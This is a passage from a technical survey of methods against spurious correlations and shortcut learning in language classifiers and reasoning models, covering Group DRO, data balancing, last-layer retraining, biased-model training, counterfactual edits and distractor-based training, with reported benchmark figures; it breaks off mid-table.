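The model then takes an ordinary training step with each group's loss multiplied by its weight. The constant η sets how fast the weights change. Suppose η is 0.1, each of the two large groups of reviews has a loss of 0.1, and each of the two small groups has a loss of 1.5. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, each small group's weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.40, and each large group's weight would fall from 0.25 to 0.10. In practice, the model improves on the small groups as their weights grow, which slows the growth.

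The weights thus depend on how badly the model does in a group, while fixed weights depend only on the group's size, even though the model may do well on a small group and badly on a large one. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses, which have no separate local minima, some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution as Group DRO. For neural networks there may be no such set. In their counterexample with two data points, a compromise model has a worst loss of 0.6, but minimizing the weighted loss with any fixed weights selects a model with a loss of 1.0 on one of the points.

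Group DRO does little without *regularisation*, measures that stop a model from fitting its training data perfectly. A large network can learn the rule "follow the cue, except in these 50 reviews" and memorise the 50. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves Group DRO little to improve, but the model still fails on new exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues observed this on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, which they divided into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". After long training with Group DRO, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 99.0% on the training data and 66.4% on the test data, hardly better than the 65.7% from ordinary training.

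When training stopped after a few passes through the data, Group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy in the worst test group, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training. Its average accuracy was lower, at 81.4% compared with 82.8%. A strong penalty on large network weights, another common form of regularisation, worked well for image models but did not help BERT.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic comments, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.9% and lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 88.9%. The 16 test groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so the researchers trained it on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of the eight identities.

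### Simple balancing as a rival

Much of this gain is available without the extra machinery. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, gave each method 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. These are the worst-group accuracies for BERT:

| Training method | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 67.6% | 61.3% |
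| **Labels sampled equally often** | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| **Groups sampled equally often** | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| **Groups subsampled to equal size** | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| **Group DRO** | 78.0% | 69.9% |

On CivilComments, simple balancing matched Group DRO to within the one to two points by which scores varied between runs. More than half of the gain came from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, which requires no information about identities. Only about 11% of the training comments are toxic, so part of what looks like reliance on a spurious cue in this dataset is a tendency to predict the rarer label too seldom.

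MNLI is the exception, probably because the cue is rare. Negation words appear in about 7% of the hypotheses, so a model needs other features for most of the data. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest, 1,521 pairs, keeps 9,126 of the 206,175 training pairs, and the loss of data cancels most of the benefit. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that Group DRO does better because it can penalise a mild correlation without removing it completely. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, sampling the groups equally often lowered worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 66.4% to 64.8%.

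A practical advantage of subsampling is that it depends little on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy across four datasets, two of them image datasets, fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for Group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling. Changing the weights of examples the model has memorised hardly affects the final model, but discarding examples stops them from supporting the shortcut.

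All of these scores also depend on using group labels to choose the length of training and other settings. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a *validation set*, examples held back from training for this purpose. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the methods' scores fell by 10 to 24 points. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Developers who cannot identify the cue cannot use group labels for either purpose.

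### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a cue may still have learned the core signal. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract, and the fault may lie only in those weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this idea with a model trained on photographs of birds in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images where the background and the type of bird could conflict. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 94%.

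*Deep feature reweighting* first trains a model in the ordinary way. It then replaces the last layer with a new one, fitted by logistic regression on a small set in which all groups are the same size. This second step takes minutes. To use more of the data, the method repeats it on ten random balanced subsets and averages the results. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%, while average accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.1%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, and average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

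According to the gradient starvation account, learning an easy feature removes the error that a model needs to learn a harder one. These results limit that account, because in most of Kirichenko and colleagues' tests the model had still learned the harder feature well enough for a new last layer to use it. The exception was a synthetic dataset in which a very simple cue (a handwritten 0 or 1) was perfectly correlated with a complex core signal (a photograph of a car or truck). Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers never extracted.

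Last-layer retraining may still leave a model partly reliant on spurious cues. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy, but that the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that Group DRO generally corrected models more than last-layer retraining did, but took longer to train.

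### Using a model's mistakes as group labels

Labelling every training example with its cue is expensive, so *Just Train Twice* replaces the labels with a guess about which examples are exceptions to the shortcut. Liu and colleagues train a first model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model from scratch with those examples repeated λ times. If the first model has learned the shortcut and little else, the examples it gets wrong are the ones where the shortcut fails.

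With the 1,000 reviews, a first model that follows the cue gets exactly the 50 exceptions wrong. Repeating them 19 times turns each small group of 25 into 475, so the cue no longer predicts the label. The method works only if the first model learns the cue before the content. If it learns to follow the content instead, its mistakes are the 100 reviews with irony or mixed verdicts. Repeating these nine times would give 900 examples in which the content misleads and 900 in which it does not, which would remove the core signal.

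On real data, the first model's mistakes are a rough guide to which examples belong to the worst group. In CivilComments, that group made up 0.9% of the training data and 7.8% of the mistakes, and the mistakes included 96.9% of the group. On MNLI, the worst group (neutral pairs with a negation word) made up 1.0% of the data and only 2.2% of the mistakes, so nearly all of the repeated examples came from other groups. Liu and colleagues still report that worst-group accuracy on MNLI rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. Idrissi and colleagues did not reproduce the gain, finding worst-group accuracy of 67.5% with Just Train Twice and 67.6% with ordinary training. On CivilComments, they found that Just Train Twice did help, scoring 67.8%, about the same as balancing the labels.

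Keeping the list of mistakes fixed seems to matter. A related method, which concentrates at each step on the examples that currently have the highest loss, reached only 68.0% on MNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. On bird photographs, Liu and colleagues found that this method kept switching its focus between the worst group and other groups. Just Train Twice also did worse on these photographs when they updated its list of mistakes often. The particular examples on the list mattered less than the share from each group. When they replaced each mistake with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by less than a point.

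The method still needs group labels for a validation set, because Liu and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on that set to choose λ and the length of the first training run. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

### Training beside a biased model

A developer who knows what the shortcut looks like can train a small model to rely on it. For natural language inference, this *biased model* might receive only the hypothesis, or only a few measures of word overlap. The main model is then trained alongside it, and examples that the biased model already predicts correctly contribute little to the main model's training. The developer discards the biased model afterwards.

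*Product of experts* is the most common way to combine them. For each possible label k, let b_k be the probability from the biased model and p_k the probability from the main one. Training multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

c_k = b_k p_k / Σⱼ b_j p_j.

The loss is −ln c_y, where y is the true label, and training updates only the main model's parameters. The main model computes p_k from a raw score z_k, with p_k proportional to exp(z_k). The derivative of the loss with respect to the true label's score is −(1 − c_y), whereas in ordinary training it is −(1 − p_y). The error signal therefore depends on how wrong the combined prediction is, not on how wrong the main model is by itself.

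Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6. In ordinary training, the error signal is 0.4.

| Biased model's probability for the true label | Combined probability | Error signal |
|---|---|---|
| **0.95** | 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.02) = 0.97 | 0.03 |
| **0.50** | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **0.05** | 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.38) = 0.07 | 0.93 |

Training examples that the biased model answers correctly have almost no effect on the main model, while those it gets wrong with high confidence have more than twice their usual effect.

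This removes the shortcut because multiplying the two models' probabilities adds their log-odds. In the 1,000 reviews, the biased model already supplies 2.94 in favour of the label that the cue indicates, so the combined prediction is best when the main model adds 2.20 for the content and nothing for the cue. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) derives the general case, which holds if the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label, as they are in the example.

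A biased model can also supply weights directly. Clark and colleagues used 1 − b_y as a baseline. This gives the 950 reviews that fit the cue a weight of 0.05 each and the 50 exceptions a weight of 0.95 each. Each group totals 47.5, so the cue again carries no information. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, tested the square of this weight, which they call *debiased focal loss*. On the reviews, squaring would make the exceptions outweigh the rest by 19 to 1, and the best rule would be to predict the opposite of what the cue indicates. Real biased models are usually less confident, and the squared weight helped in the paper's tests.

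Reweighting helps little when a cue only rules a label out. Clark and colleagues added a number to each MNLI hypothesis that matched the true label only 3% of the time, so it nearly always ruled out one of the three labels. The biased model assigned the true label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, which made the weights nearly equal. On test data with random numbers, ordinary training scored 68.1%, reweighting 70.4% and product of experts 77.3%. A model trained with random numbers scored 78.9%.

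### When the biased model is unreliable

Product of experts can teach a model the opposite shortcut if the cue works only in some cases. In another of Clark and colleagues' experiments, the added number was usually informative, but it was random in a fifth of the examples, and a second marker showed which kind of example it was. The biased model was not given this marker, so it always relied on the number. The main model learned to cancel out the biased model's influence when the marker showed that the number was random. Without the biased model, it assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the number indicated, whereas an unbiased model would have assigned it a third.

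Their remedy, *learned-mixin*, has the main model set the biased model's weight for each input x. The combined prediction is proportional to p_k · b_k^g(x), where g(x) is learned and non-negative. This is product of experts when g(x) = 1 and ordinary training when g(x) = 0. In the experiment with the marker, g(x) went to zero on the random examples and averaged 1.91 on the others. Accuracy rose from 71.9% with product of experts to 75.8% with learned-mixin.

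The main model can still set g(x) near zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues saw this on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test with a distracting sentence added to each passage. Learned-mixin scored 42.3, about the same as ordinary training at 42.5. When they added a penalty for a weak contribution from the biased model, the score rose to 51.8, but the score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 80.6 to 75.9. They chose the strength of the penalty using scores on Adversarial SQuAD, so 51.8 is probably too optimistic. The biased model in that run was also designed to ignore pronouns and numbers, because the distracting sentences never share these with the question. With a biased model that didn't use this knowledge of the test, the score was 48.3.

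*Confidence regularisation* takes a different approach and keeps every example in use. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, first train a "teacher" model in the ordinary way. A second model of the same kind then learns to match the teacher's probabilities instead of the original labels, but with lower confidence on examples that a biased model can solve. If the biased model gives the true label a probability of β and the teacher gives label k a probability of t_k, the new target is

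s_k = t_k^(1−β) / Σⱼ t_j^(1−β).

If the teacher's probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, a β of 0.8 changes them to 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26, while a β of 0.1 changes them to 0.87, 0.06 and 0.06. In both cases the model still learns the right label from the example, whereas with product of experts the example's error signal would shrink towards zero as β rises.

This seems to change the second model's answers only if the teacher has fitted the exceptions. If the teacher follows the best rule for the 1,000 reviews, the average target when cue and content conflict gives the cue's label 56% instead of 68%, so the second model would give the same answers with less confidence. If the teacher has memorised the training reviews and gives each true label 99%, the average target in these conflicts gives the content's label 62%.

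### Weak models that find the shortcut themselves

The biased models discussed so far require someone to describe the shortcut. A *weak learner*, a model with little capacity or little training, finds the shortcut without a description because it tends to pick up the easiest pattern in the data. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* uses a model trained on only a small part of the data as its biased model.

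*Learning from Failure*, a method that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, trains a weak model and the main model at the same time. The weak model's loss favours examples it already predicts well. The main model's training weights each example by ln b_y / (ln b_y + ln p_y), where b_y and p_y are the probabilities that the weak and main models assign to the true label. If p_y is 0.6, the weight is 0.09 when b_y is 0.95 and 0.85 when b_y is 0.05. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 70.2% on MNLI and from 57.4% to 58.8% on CivilComments, well short of Group DRO on both.

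A weak learner can get an example right because it contains a spurious cue or because it is easy. "The food was terrible" is easy to classify as a negative review because of the word "terrible", which is the core signal. Reducing the weight of such examples wastes good data, and how much is wasted depends on how weak the learner is.

### HANS scores and what they cost

HANS, the challenge set for word-overlap shortcuts, shows how much these methods achieve against a cue that the developers knew in advance. Clark and colleagues gave their biased model five measures of similarity between premise and hypothesis, including whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. They report these accuracies for BERT:

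| Training method | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| **Reweighting by 1 − b_y** | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| **Product of experts** | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| **Learned-mixin** | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| **Learned-mixin with penalty** | 66.2% | 84.0% |

Simple reweighting did best, but the ranking is unreliable because HANS scores vary so much between training runs. Clark and colleagues noticed this high variance too. When Utama and colleagues ran each method five times, ordinary training averaged 61.1% on HANS, learned-mixin 64.9%, product of experts 69.2% and confidence regularisation 69.1%. The scores for product of experts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so its gain of about eight points over ordinary training is credible, but a difference of one or two points between methods could be due to chance.

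Confidence regularisation improved accuracy mainly on two of the three shortcuts in HANS. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 57.9% to 67.2% when it was a grammatical unit of the premise. For other hypotheses whose words all appear in the premise, it rose only from 72.4% to 73.3%. These scores are all well below the 97% that the three linguists reached on HANS.

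The methods differed more in how much accuracy they lost on ordinary data. Product of experts lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set, while confidence regularisation lost nothing. Some loss is unavoidable if a model gives up a cue that predicts the label, as in the 1,000 reviews. Utama and colleagues found that product of experts lost accuracy mostly on examples that the biased model could solve and the main model had learned little from. Adding the biased model back at test time restored ordinary accuracy but brought back the poor HANS scores.

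Confidence regularisation also improved *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The average gap between the two on MNLI fell from 9.0 to 5.4 points. Only part of the improvement on HANS came from weakening the shortcut. Learning from a teacher without any adjustment for the cue raised the score from 61.1% to 64.4%.

Reweighting does much more harm when few training examples break the correlation. In Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, almost 80% of the training examples can be classified correctly from word overlap alone. The biased model was right with over 80% confidence on 53% of the training examples, compared with 12% in MNLI. Utama and colleagues tested the models on PAWS, a challenge set of question pairs with nearly the same words.

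| Training method | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates | Quora, duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 96.9% | 9.8% | 88.4% |
| **Product of experts** | 71.0% | 49.9% | 80.8% |
| **Learned-mixin** | 69.7% | 51.7% | 77.5% |
| **Confidence regularisation** | 91.0% | 19.8% | 85.0% |

Product of experts made the model less likely to answer "duplicate", and it gained 40 points on non-duplicates while losing 26 on duplicates. The model had moved its threshold at least as much as it had learned to compare the questions. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data, confidence regularisation reached 77.1% overall, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training. Weighting seems to work better once the data contain enough exceptions to the spurious cue.

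Studies also differ on whether accuracy on ordinary data falls. In fact verification, where a model compares a claim with evidence, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a biased model that saw only the claim. Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on a balanced test set from 56.5% to 66.3%, and its accuracy on ordinary data rose slightly, from 86.0% to 86.5%. Utama and colleagues report a smaller gain on that test set, from 57.9% to 61.7%, and a drop on ordinary data from 85.8% to 83.3%.

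### Whether to balance every correlation away

These methods target one correlation at a time. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue against the more ambitious goal of removing them all. That goal has some support, since any word can mislead a model in some context. For example, "amazing" usually signals a good review, but not when it follows "not". A strict standard would therefore require every word to occur equally often with every label.

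They first show that balancing single words is not enough. Suppose a training set has four reviews, where "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Pairs of words would need balancing too, and by the same reasoning so would longer combinations.

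But balancing the word pairs would leave nothing to learn. It would mean adding "very good" as a negative review, "not bad" as another, and so on, until the four phrases occurred equally often with both labels. In general, a dataset balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text contains no information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all spurious correlations and keep enough of the signal, and whether an algorithm could find it.

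They also doubt that such a dataset would be desirable. Readers constantly fill gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model could not understand ordinary text without them. The researchers would rather have models learn which contexts override a default, such as negation and sarcasm, and decline to answer when the text does not give enough information. To illustrate the current problem, they gave a RoBERTa model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The model classified the sentence as positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of the words "great" and "surprise".

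This is a good argument against balancing everything, but it is much weaker against balancing a single cue that someone has judged irrelevant. A toxicity classifier does not need the default assumption that comments about a religion are toxic. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think developers should discourage. They also concede that a model might still learn who was president in a given year from a dataset that balances out the general fact of who is president.

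*Informativeness and Invariance* reaches the compatible conclusion that identifying which correlations are harmful requires knowledge of the subject. Joshi and colleagues' distinction between irrelevant and necessary features is one way to apply this knowledge.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research on these methods still mostly uses small classifiers. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses BERT to compare a new method with Group DRO and others on MNLI and CivilComments. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives each example its own weight and needs group labels only for the validation set. It had the best worst-group accuracy among methods of this kind on three image datasets and was competitive on CivilComments. In the bird photographs, images with a background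 somewhere between land and water kept a fairly high weight even when the bird matched the background. A single weight per group cannot distinguish these images from others in the same group.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), which is about images, describes Group DRO as highly sensitive to its random starting point and to noisy examples in small groups early in training. It therefore keeps the group weights equal for the first few passes through the data, then lets them change. Any method that gives more weight to errors is vulnerable to noise, because a mislabelled example looks just like an exception to the cue.

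There is little direct evidence about how well these methods work on current large language models, and some do not transfer easily. Group DRO and balancing need a fixed set of labels, which a chatbot writing free text does not have. The last layer of a language model chooses among tens of thousands of next words or word pieces, so refitting it on a few balanced examples is not the same simple regression. Many applications also no longer involve training on a large labelled dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommended this change in 2022, partly because a model that sees only a few examples has less opportunity to learn their quirks, though Song and colleagues found that models can also pick up shortcuts from examples in a prompt.

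When developers fine-tune a large model on labelled data, reweighting can only emphasize exceptions to the cue that are already in the data. The ambiance reviews that Wichers and colleagues used for training contain none, so reweighting them would not help. Product of experts would not help either, because a biased model that learned the cue would be right every time, and as its confidence approached 100%, the main model's error signal would vanish.

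## Adding examples in which the cue misleads or means nothing

When the training data contain no exceptions to a cue, as with the ambiance reviews, someone has to write them. To create *counterfactually augmented data*, an editor edits an example just enough to change its label, and the model trains on both versions. Contrast sets use the same kind of edit for testing.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews in this way. One reviewer had described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and given the film 3 stars out of 10. A worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating to 8 stars. Only the verdict changed along with the label, so the words "sports movie" occur once with each label and cannot predict it.

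In the 1,000-review example, the cue word appears in 475 positive and 25 negative reviews. If editors add a copy of each review with the verdict reversed and the cue word unchanged, they add 475 negative and 25 positive reviews that contain the word. It then appears in 500 reviews with each label, and its log-odds fall from 2.94 to zero. The editors do not need to know that the word is a cue, whereas group labels and most biased models require someone to identify it first.

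Kaushik and colleagues collected edits for 2,440 reviews, at about five minutes and $0.65 per edit. They then compared BERT models trained on the same number of reviews, with and without edits:

| Training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3,400 original reviews** | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| **1,700 original reviews and their edited versions** | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

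The gain on edited reviews is the weakest evidence, because the training and test edits came from the same group of workers and may share those workers' habits. BERT could tell edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time. Nobody edited the Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts, so the gains of about four to five points there are more convincing. Simple word-counting models trained on only the original or only the edited reviews relied on words like "horror" and "romantic", but these words stopped predicting the label once the two sets were combined.

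For natural language inference, workers edited the premise or the hypothesis of pairs from SNLI. A model given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, and 44.0% when the same number of pairs included edits. The edits had therefore removed much of the cue. With the same change in training data, BERT's accuracy on pairs with edited premises rose from 44.6% to 64.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 77.8% to 73.5%.

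### When editors change only part of the core signal

Edited data can also teach a model to ignore features it needs. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe a premise in which a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the hypothesis a contradiction. Every other word occurs with both labels, so a model that learns from this pair will rely only on the verb and will miss the contradiction in a hypothesis about three children.

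A core feature that editors leave unchanged looks just like a spurious cue, since both stay the same when the label changes. Suppose restaurant reviewers give their verdict through comments on the food and the service, and editors change only the comments on the food. Praise for the service will then occur equally often with both labels, just like the word "ambiance", and the model will learn to ignore both.

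Joshi and He proved that such incomplete edits can be worse than none. They analysed a linear model in which the cue and the core signal are equally strong during training, but the cue is uninformative at test time. Training with edits there increases error if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core signal (measured by the squared length of its mean).

They then sorted real SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 pairs of original and edited examples with a single type of edit. The baseline model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. These are the average accuracies over five runs on different types of edit:

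| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary examples** | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| **Words replaced** | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| **Words inserted** | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| **Phrases replaced** | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Models did well on the type of edit they had trained on but often did worse than the baseline on the others. Training on insertions lowered performance on negation by 14 points. Training on replacements of whole phrases transferred best, probably because this category is broad enough to include many of the other changes. Accuracy on MNLI, which neither the editors nor the model had seen, rose when Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the number of examples at 1,400.

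Collecting more edits did not have the same effect. The edited data beat ordinary data on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples, presumably because workers kept making the same kinds of changes. The benefit also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edited data and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa, which was pre-trained on more text, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% without.

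Editors can even strengthen a cue. Adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, and the edited data linked negation words to contradictions more strongly than the original data did. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but no contradiction, models trained on edited data scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data. Both kinds of model scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads.

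Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that adding edited pairs improved accuracy on data from other sources, but adding a similar number of ordinary pairs helped just as much. The edits also sometimes made models less robust on challenge examples. If an edit takes a worker as long as writing a new example, there is little reason to pay for edits as training data. Huang and colleagues still thought experts might do better by targeting particular shortcuts.

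The method may have worked better for film reviews because a reviewer usually expresses a verdict in many places, so the editor has to change all of them. In a sentence pair, changing one word is often enough to change the label, and the rest of the core signal stays the same.

### Generating new examples and filtering them

A language model can write new training examples much faster than crowd workers can, but it reproduces the cues in the data it learned from. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 on inference data to write a premise, a label and a matching hypothesis. Many of its labels were wrong at first, so the researchers trained it to give each hypothesis a low probability when paired with a wrong label. They kept only the examples for which a separate classifier predicted the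 same label with high confidence.

The next step was to filter out examples that strengthened a cue. Wu and colleagues listed features that should not predict the label, including single words, pairs of words, the length of the hypothesis, word overlap, and the prediction of a model that sees only the hypothesis. For each feature and label, they computed

z = (p − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n),

where n is the number of examples with the feature and p is the share of them that have the label. If a word occurs in 1,200 examples and half of these are contradictions, z is 12.2. With the same share in only 12 examples, z is 1.2, which could easily be chance. The filter adds examples in batches and rejects any that combine a label with one of the features that currently predict it most strongly.

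This filter rejected about 85% of the examples that GPT-2 generated after training on SNLI, which confirms that adding the generated data without filtering it would have made the cues stronger. To reduce rejections, Wu and colleagues also trained the generator to avoid the words and other features that led to them.

BERT's accuracy on HANS was 54.4% after training on the original MNLI data. It rose to 62.6% when filtered examples were added, and to 67.7% when the original data was filtered as well. Removing original examples slightly lowered accuracy on MNLI's development set, from 83.9% to 82.6%, while adding examples without removing any raised it to 84.7%.

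The gain of 13 points on HANS is partly due to a low starting point. Utama and colleagues' ordinary BERT models started almost seven points higher, and their product of experts, which used no new data, slightly beat the best result here. The filtered dataset was also almost twice as large as the original. Larger models gained less from added examples. RoBERTa-large rose from 75.7% to 78.7%, with a standard deviation of more than two points between runs.

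### Distractors in reasoning problems

A counterfactual edit changes the answer and leaves the cue in place, while a *distractor* is text added to a problem without changing its answer. Training on problems with distractors can teach a model to ignore the added text.

Much of this work uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM-IC, a 2023 benchmark, adds an irrelevant sentence to these problems. Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher recount in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) that one such sentence could make models of that time fail problems they had previously solved. The models became more robust when shown worked examples that also contained irrelevant facts.

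A single added sentence gives little control over how distracting a problem is. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces GSM-DC, which generates each problem from a graph. Every node is a quantity, and arrows show which quantities are needed to compute it. The program first picks the chain of nodes that leads to the answer, then adds distractor nodes. These may depend on nodes in the chain, but no node in the chain depends on them, so the answer stays the same however many distractors there are.

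Finally, the program turns each node into a sentence and shuffles the sentences. In a simple problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. A distractor might be that the Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T Supermarkets, which doesn't change the answer of 4.

The program has the correct chain, so it can check every step of a solution. *Step accuracy* counts a solution as correct only if all its equations are right and each uses only quantities that have already been defined. On problems that need five steps, the step accuracy of Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and that of GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Accuracy on final answers also fell but stayed relatively high. A single wrong step makes a solution fail on step accuracy,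 even if its final answer is right.

Distractors reduced accuracy more when a problem needed more steps. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as growing with a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of 0.49 for Grok-3-Beta at five steps. That doesn't fit the step accuracies well, because the error rate would nearly quadruple between one and fifteen distractors, but it actually rose from 57% to 81%.

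### Training with weak and strong distractors

Yang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 30,000 generated problems with up to 15 steps. They varied the number of distractors in the training problems and measured step accuracy on problems of the same length and on longer ones of 16 to 22 steps.

| Training problems | With distractors, up to 15 steps | With distractors, 16–22 steps | No distractors, up to 15 steps | No distractors, 16–22 steps |
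|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No distractors** | 35.9% | 13.2% | 82.0% | 17.1% |
| **Few distractors** | 64.8% | 6.9% | 67.3% | 7.1% |
| **Many distractors** | 78.0% | 18.6% | 82.3% | 19.9% |
| **A mixture** | 73.2% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 15.6% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on distracting problems of lengths seen in training, without lowering accuracy on clean ones. Training with few distractors was worse than training with none on three of the four tests, so adding only a little noise to the data is risky. However, the same program generated the distractors for training and testing. The longer problems test whether the model can reason for more steps, not whether it would ignore a different kind of distractor.

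A *process reward model*, which scores partial solutions, can help further while the main model solves problems. Yang and colleagues trained one to recognise steps that contained irrelevant quantities or wrong arithmetic. The main model then proposed several next steps at a time, and the search continued only from the highest-scoring ones. For the model trained with many distractors, this raised step accuracy on the longer problems from 18.6% to 24.2%, and on problems of familiar length from 78.0% to 79.5%. The search requires extra computation for every problem.

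### A model that invents its own distractions

A fixed set of distractors becomes less useful as a model learns to ignore them. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) deal with this by having one model both write misleading hints and learn to resist them. For each mathematics problem, the model

- tries to solve the problem eight times without a hint,
- writes two hints that sound plausible but should lead to a wrong answer, and
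- tries the problem eight more times with each hint.

A program checks all the answers. The reward for writing hint h for problem q is

R(q, h) = p(q) − p(q, h),

where p(q) is the success rate without a hint and p(q, h) the success rate with it. If the model succeeds in seven of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the hint earns 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.5. If it succeeds only once without the hint, the reward cannot exceed 0.125. The hint writer therefore gains most from problems that the model can solve but gets wrong when misled. Reinforcement learning also rewards correct answers, both with and without hints.

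The hints usually begin with a valid step and then add a false one. One problem is to count the numbers below 1,000 that keep their value when read in the smallest base that allows their digits. The hint is to count only numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2, but the correct count is 279 and includes every number with a 9 in it.

Training improved results even on problems without hints. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.8% to 58.0%, while DAPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reached 52.1% with the same training budget. Hints that Gemini 3 Flash had written in advance helped less and lost their effect over time. They lowered the model's success rate by more than five points in 3.9% of training steps in the first half of the run and 1.0% in the second. The hints that the model kept rewriting did so in 18.4% of steps in the first half and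 20.4% in the second.

Zhang and colleagues also tested distractors that the training had not used, written by Gemini 3 Flash from separate instructions. The results were mixed:

| Benchmark with added distractors | Accuracy lost before training | Accuracy lost after training |
|---|---|---|
| **GSMIR** (school mathematics) | 3.0 | 3.1 |
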